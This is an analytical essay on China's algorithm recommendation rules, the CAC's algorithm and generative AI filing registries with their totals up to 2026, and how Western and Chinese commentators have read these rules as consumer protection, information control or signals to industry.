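Bit Wise quoted two scholars who disagreed about whether registration works like a licence, which would let regulators decide what companies release rather than only keep a record of it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, reported lawyers' observation that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had come to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

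Zhang and Sheehan are closer than these passages suggest. Zhang writes in the introduction to the same article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, that the assessment before launch makes China the only country with "a licensing requirement" for generative AI services. She argues more broadly that China regulates AI leniently to help its industry grow. A formal licensing requirement is compatible with that argument if officials apply it gently, so the two may differ mainly over how strict the authorities are in practice.

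According to Bit Wise, whether filing amounts to registration or a licence depends on which filing a company is making. For recommendation algorithms, the Provisions describe a form of registration in which the company files after launch and officials check that the materials are complete. Liu likewise argues that Chinese law should treat this filing as a "factual" administrative act, generally one that does not itself grant or remove rights, though he notes that its legal status is disputed. For a public chatbot, officials test the model before launch and can block its release. This filing is in effect a licence, even though the generative AI measures refer companies to the Provisions' filing procedure.

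The evidence for this distinction is good but incomplete. It comes from a few lawyers, who sometimes contradicted one another and agreed that the process kept changing. The Guangzhou guide supports them on the main point, since it requires a large model to pass both a provincial and a national review to get a filing number.

The government publishes only successful filings, not refusals, which makes it harder to judge how strict the system is. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change its model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily met resistance, since research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them to the public.

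A leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-type apps in July 2023. Zhang identifies the store as Apple's and writes that the authorities ordered the removal. The store's message to developers, which Han Kun quotes, referred to permits that included one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but the algorithm registry belongs to the CAC. The removal therefore shows that missing permits could keep an app off the market, but not that a missing algorithm filing would, so it doesn't prove that the registry is a licensing system.

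English-language news reports have added to the confusion. When the CAC published 487 deep synthesis filings in August 2024, Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China* called them approvals, but they were entries in the original registry, where acceptance is largely a formality.

### Two lists and their totals

The two procedures produce separate lists. The first, the algorithm registry, contains algorithms filed under the Provisions and the deep synthesis rules. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 added each month. The newsletter does not distinguish between the two lists, but the count is far too high for the large-model filings, so it evidently refers to the algorithm registry. The count probably excludes recommendation algorithms such as Weibo's,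 which would make the registry's full total higher.

The second list covers generative AI services and has two columns, one for national filings and one for local registrations. The CAC publishes running totals for it. A company with its own model completes a national filing. A company whose app uses a model that someone else has already filed only needs to register with the local CAC office, and according to the Guangzhou guide, it can leave out the security assessment report.

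| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

National filings grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. Local registrations grew faster, by 520 compared with 330 over the same periods. These figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). More companies are evidently building products on already tested models, and local registration, the lighter procedure, spares officials from testing the same model again.

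### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The original duties remain in place. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of China's AI rules, still lists the filing and the security assessment among the main requirements of the Provisions. Most of the recent changes concern generative AI.

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of large-model filings and was considering thoroughly reviewing only high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs. Beijing has since reported that by February 2026 it had completed filings for 216 large models and cut the average time to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Two months is longer than the 30 working days that the Provisions allow for an ordinary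 algorithm filing.

The CAC has also begun to identify particular kinds of service in its announcements. In July 2026 the authorities published filings for seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence (Sina, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). The September and October filings included three more phone services and one that interacts with users in a human-like way.

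On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the algorithm registry's website with a single system for generative AI, recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. Companies file through it, and the public can look up filings there. In its notice, the CAC announced no change to who must file or what they must submit. The algorithm and generative AI lists also remain separate for now. On 20 November the CAC published its latest generative AI totals in a separate announcement, as before.

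## How Western readers interpreted the rules

Western commentary on the Provisions began on 27 August 2021, the day the CAC released the draft. Several of the main interpretations appeared within three weeks, before the CAC changed the text in several ways. Most of these early commentators saw both consumer protection and political control in the draft but disagreed over which mattered more.

### A pioneering law for consumers

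The China Project's *Editor's note for Friday, August 27, 2021* (2021) quoted Kendra Schaefer, a technology specialist at the consultancy Trivium China, who wrote that day that China's technology regulation had been keeping pace with the EU's data rules and had now "gone beyond them". It also quoted Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, one of DigiChina's translators, who called China "a thought and regulatory leader". Creemers argued that Western democracies could have required political balance on YouTube or Twitter, as many countries do for broadcasters, but had chosen to leave the platforms alone.

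Kyle Freeman, a lawyer and partner at Dezan Shira & Associates, told Fortune that the draft went far beyond the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Freeman thought the rules were generally good for consumers but warned that free services might get worse or start to charge (Barrett, 2021, *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first*).

The China Story's newsletter *Neican*, which used China Law Translate's version of the draft, also emphasised the power to opt out. It compared the draft with the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Senate in June 2021, and suggested that an early start could give China more influence over global rules.

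Creemers himself gave the best reply to the consumer reading in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), a forum of three contributors that appeared with the draft translation. He pointed out that the rules cover internet companies but not the algorithms that government bodies use. They give people rights as consumers and employees but avoid giving them strong rights against the state. The Provisions therefore let a shopper object to an app's pricing algorithm, but not to an algorithm the police use.

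### Were the Provisions a world first?

Chinese commentators made the strongest claims that the Provisions were new. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a March 2022 article, calls them the world's first specific legal norms for recommendation algorithms in internet services. A 2021 opinion piece from the state broadcaster CGTN had already suggested that China's handling of large technology companies "may be the new gold standard", ahead of the EU's proposed Digital Services Act (DSA).

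Some of the individual duties predated the provisions. In an interview for *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers, 2021), Creemers said that a 2019 Chinese consumer law already let people switch off algorithmic services. He probably meant the E-Commerce Law, which requires platforms that tailor search results to a shopper's habits to offer untailored results too. An EU regulation from the same year required search engines and online marketplaces to disclose the main factors behind their rankings.

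The Provisions were new because they brought such duties together in one binding national instrument on recommendation algorithms. The DSA became law in October 2022, more than seven months after the Provisions took effect.

| | The Provisions | The DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Option without personal profiling | Required of all providers, unless they offer an off switch | Required of very large platforms and search engines |
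| Explanation for users | Basic principles, purposes and main workings | Main parameters and why they matter |
| Officially approved content | Providers must display it prominently | No equivalent duty |
| Maximum fine | 100,000 yuan | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The Provisions and the EU's DSA have similar rules on opting out. Creemers expected this, because the EU and China faced the same problem and "there are only so many different possible solutions". The two texts differ most on content and penalties. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess risks to matters such as free expression and elections, while Article 11 of the Provisions specifies which values platforms should promote.

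The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, eight months before the CAC's draft, so China's being first does not mean that Europe followed it. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's separate AI Act, but it moved too slowly and they had to proceed without a foreign model. Sheehan considers global leadership a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. A government seeking prestige in AI regulation would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, he argues, and the Provisions never mention "artificial intelligence".

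### An instrument of information control

Bundtzen (2022), a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, argues in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* that China is "hijacking" the reasoning of digital governance to tighten its hold on public debate. She accepts that the Provisions address concerns that democracies share, including user control and social harm. But she argues that users can choose only within the limits of what the Party considers "positive energy", and that officials could use tags, keywords and algorithm logs to monitor the public mood.

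The dispute over Toutiao, to which Sheehan traces the rules, supports much of this. Creemers explained in the DigiChina forum that removing material through censorship and supplying it through propaganda were no longer enough, because when information is abundant, whoever ranks it has much of the power. *Neican* described social stability as perhaps the most important part of the draft for the government.

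Bundtzen's argument is weaker on some details. She attributes the ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" to the rules in force, although the CAC had deleted it from the final text. She also warns that Beijing could use TikTok to influence foreign elections. That concern is about the Party's power over TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Provisions govern services in mainland China, where ByteDance runs Douyin instead. Article 28 does give officials access to logs and data, but Bundtzen cites no case of officials using it to monitor the public mood.

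The Provisions may also have added less power than she suggests. Creemers told Schoenmakers that propaganda officials could already phone media organisations and tell them what to prioritise. In his view, the draft gave this practice a clearer procedure and a legal basis, in line with Xi Jinping's aim of governing through law.

Some Western readers also suspected that Beijing wanted companies' technical secrets. When the first filings appeared in August 2022, Bloomberg, the BBC and CNBC speculated that companies might have handed over sensitive details such as source code. Musser, in *Don't Assume China's AI Regulations Are Just a Power Play*, replied that many items on the filing forms were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters. He acknowledged that officials could demand more under the National Security Law of 2015, but said the registry did not seem to be moving in that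 direction.

Schaefer answered the broader argument in April 2023, on a podcast with Daum about the CAC's draft rules for generative AI. The transcript is The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. She said Chinese internet policy in general mixes "a little bit of sweet and a little bit of sour". It increases state control over information but also includes genuine consumer protections, some stronger than those in Western democracies. In her account, foreign readers see the censorship and assume the protections are fake.

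Her explanation was that the Chinese state largely exempts itself from privacy rules, so it gives up little by enforcing them against companies. She called this a "wild oversimplification", but it does explain how the state can be sincere about both halves of the Provisions. It works less well where the two halves conflict, as when a user who turns off personalisation still gets the content that Article 11 requires.

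### A signal to technology companies

Creemers thought the message to companies mattered as much as the wording. He told Schoenmakers that the draft was part of a "Great Rectification", in which Beijing was telling its largest technology companies that they were no longer special. He said the regulations had "a substantive element" and "a performative element". He compared them with a statement the Supreme People's Court made around the same time, which declared that working from 9am to 9pm six days a week was illegal, although it had always been illegal.

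He also had an explanation for the timing. Three or four years earlier, Chinese contacts had told him that the government was waiting to regulate the companies until they were strong enough to withstand it. By 2021, he said, they were strong enough, and regulators also saw a chance to win bigger budgets and more prestige.

This interpretation accounts for the small fines. Creemers explained that since 1996 ministries had been unable to set fines above 30,000 yuan for business-related breaches of their own rules. He expected the limit to rise after a recent change in the law on administrative penalties, and the final text did raise the maximum. He also predicted that the legislature would later adopt the rules with much heavier punishments, perhaps in a revised consumer protection law. The ban on price discrimination by trading platforms that took effect in February 2026 still came from regulators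 rather than the legislature.

Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute, the forum's third contributor, read the rules as a signal that no part of the digital economy would escape scrutiny. He concluded that China would not let regulation lag behind data and AI algorithms. Zhang (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that China's strategic leniency towards AI companies may give them a short-term advantage over European and American rivals but risks regulatory lags that could lead to accidents or even disasters. Triolo was writing during a crackdown on large platforms and Zhang after the arrival of ChatGPT, so the difference may partly reflect a change in Beijing's priorities.

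The main weakness of the signalling view is that a warning does not need a registry, filing deadlines or detailed duties towards delivery riders. The CAC was still running compliance campaigns in 2026, long after companies had received the warning. Creemers's account better explains why the draft appeared in 2021 than why the rules have lasted.

### Could regulators enforce them?

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked how an app like Douyin, whose algorithm picks one video after another to keep people watching, could comply with the draft's ban on addicting users. Control over tags would not help much, because explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses videos. The app also relies on which videos a person watches and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they click. TikTok already let users download their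 data, but in practice this meant a spreadsheet with thousands of rows.

That left switching personalisation off, and Toner doubted that many people would do it, since the recommendations are what make the app enjoyable.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at ABI Research, told Barrett that the regulator cannot check an algorithm with the equivalent of a crash test. "This is not like a car safety requirement", he said. Barrett added that the best programmers work for the companies, and that an algorithm would be hard to monitor after its review.

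In ChinaTalk's *Is China showing us the way in regulating algorithms?* (the site is separate from the newsletter of the same name), a Dutch commentator who summarised China Law Translate's version of the final text gave an example from a project they had worked on. The project aimed to predict where a tour operator's customers would want to travel next. The team could use either a traditional statistical model, with known weights for each piece of customer data, or machine learning. The engineers said nobody would be able to explain the machine learning option, even to the team.

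Xiong Jie, whose article CSIS translated, thought the Provisions would push companies to choose algorithms that people could understand and audit. In a simple method such as linear regression, each piece of data about a user has a visible weight, so an auditor can trace a prediction back to its causes. A deep neural network passes the data through many layers, and the intermediate values often have no real-world meaning. If Xiong is right, the difficulty of explaining current systems is a reason for the rules as well as an obstacle to them. But companies that switched to simpler algorithms would have to accept weaker predictions, and Article 16 does not clearly require them to do that.

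Vague wording can also change behaviour without precise enforcement. Barrett noted that companies regulate themselves when they do not know exactly what is allowed. The drawback is that they may become most cautious about whatever officials punish most heavily, which in China is likely to be political content.

### Daum's interpretation

Daum gave his fullest available account on the same 2023 podcast as Schaefer. He was discussing the generative AI draft and Chinese internet regulation generally, so his remarks apply to the Provisions only as part of the longer history of that regulation.

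Bill Clinton once compared controlling the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Daum thought he was right, though people often cite China's censorship as proof that he was wrong. In Daum's view, Chinese regulators keep adding nails because the Jell-O keeps slipping. They have written separate rules for livestreaming, comment sections, instant messaging, e-commerce, algorithms and AI. Their core worries each time have been misinformation, content that could cause instability and, more recently, personal information and data security.

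Daum thought the generative AI draft was better understood as an attempt to apply existing law to a new technology than as a censorship measure alone. He saw little difference between the technology it covered and the "deep synthesis" that the CAC had begun regulating three months earlier. In his written overview of the draft, he grouped its aims under censorship, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation, and privacy and data protection. He said China's censorship is unusually broad, but other countries share the remaining concerns.

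He called such rules a "band aid" and contrasted them with long-term plans, such as those for pooled computing power and a national data market. He complained that foreign governments and media often treat the two as equally important and seize on whichever is newest. Regulators could act quickly partly because they were willing to retreat later.

The draft required training data to be true and accurate, and Daum asked how that would apply to an old picture of a unicorn. The content is false because unicorns do not exist, but the file may be an accurate copy of a famous work. He also found the copyright rule circular because it banned infringing data without settling whether training on a work infringes copyright. Sheehan notes that the final version was significantly less restrictive.

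Daum distinguished rules for new industries, which are often aspirational and leave room for businesses to develop, from rules about speech. China regulated speech long before the internet, and breaking those rules has "very real consequences". Even so, he said, the speech rules mainly target disturbances. He cited 2013 measures that extended public-order offences to online rumours but tied punishment to effects such as serious disorder or damage to the country's image. Much forbidden content therefore stays online until it causes trouble, while the threat of punishment discourages people from posting harmless content too.

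Like Schaefer, Daum described an idea of privacy different from that in Europe and America, where privacy law often limits the government. The Chinese government presents itself as protecting people's information from companies and other users, while keeping access for itself. For example, people can usually post under an alias, but the platform must be able to connect it to a real name. Daum compared this to a surveillance camera that nobody watches until someone reports a problem.

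Daum's distinction fits the Provisions' weak penalties for many user protections and their firmer treatment of content. It fits the labour rules less well, because officials returned repeatedly to delivery algorithms after 2022 even though these have little to do with speech. The pattern he described has otherwise held up. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that compliance requirements have since led some large platforms to suspend human-like roleplay agents pending review.

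### Patches or building blocks?

Schaefer emphasised that regulators define what an algorithm does instead of naming a product, which makes the rules look less improvised. Rules on "recommendation" therefore also cover delivery scheduling, because both kinds of system take in constantly changing data from many people and tell them what to see or do next. Similarly, the deep synthesis rules, which the CAC finalised five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, responded to fears about deepfakes but also covered chatbots.

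Even with a broad definition, the CAC had to write new rules. The deep synthesis rules covered ChatGPT-style products but included little about training data, and the generative AI draft followed in less than five months. Schaefer compared Chinese regulators to startups that "fail fast and often", which is close to Daum's view.

Sheehan pays more attention to the lasting effects of each round of rules. He says policy passes through a "funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the Party, debate among scholars, journalists and companies, and the bureaucracy. The order varies, and ideas move back and forth between layers. He found no sign that Xi had personally managed the AI rules. Adding the other agencies to the Provisions after the draft gave them a stake in the result and strengthened enforcement.

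This process produced tools that regulators could reuse. Sheehan calls the algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding" because later rules could simply require companies to file in it. The registry also reflects a belief that officials need to understand individual algorithms. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, covering functions such as recommendation and content filtering.

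Daum's and Sheehan's accounts of how the rules come about are broadly compatible, since Sheehan also describes regulators issuing a new document whenever an old one proves inadequate. A rule that begins as a quick fix can still produce a useful tool, as happened with the registry. The registry's extension to deep synthesis and generative AI, and the CAC's single filing website of November 2026, support Sheehan on this point. A Lawfare article describes generative AI registration as a gate that keeps out every company that fails to meet state standards.

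They differ more over what the repairs will lead to. In 2023, Sheehan expected a comprehensive AI law, after the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft. Three years later, a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* described three drafts by academic groups and called their future uncertain. There is a precedent for such drafts becoming law, since a scholars' draft from 2019 preceded the Personal Information Protection Law. China still regulates AI through separate instruments, as Daum's account suggests it would.

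Another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion took a position close to Daum's, observing that both China and the United States have regulated AI much as they regulated the internet. The contributor considered China's generative AI rules thoughtfully structured but thought they mostly do not anticipate the technology's longer-term effects. Other governments can still learn from the rules which regulatory tools work, even if they would use those tools for different ends.
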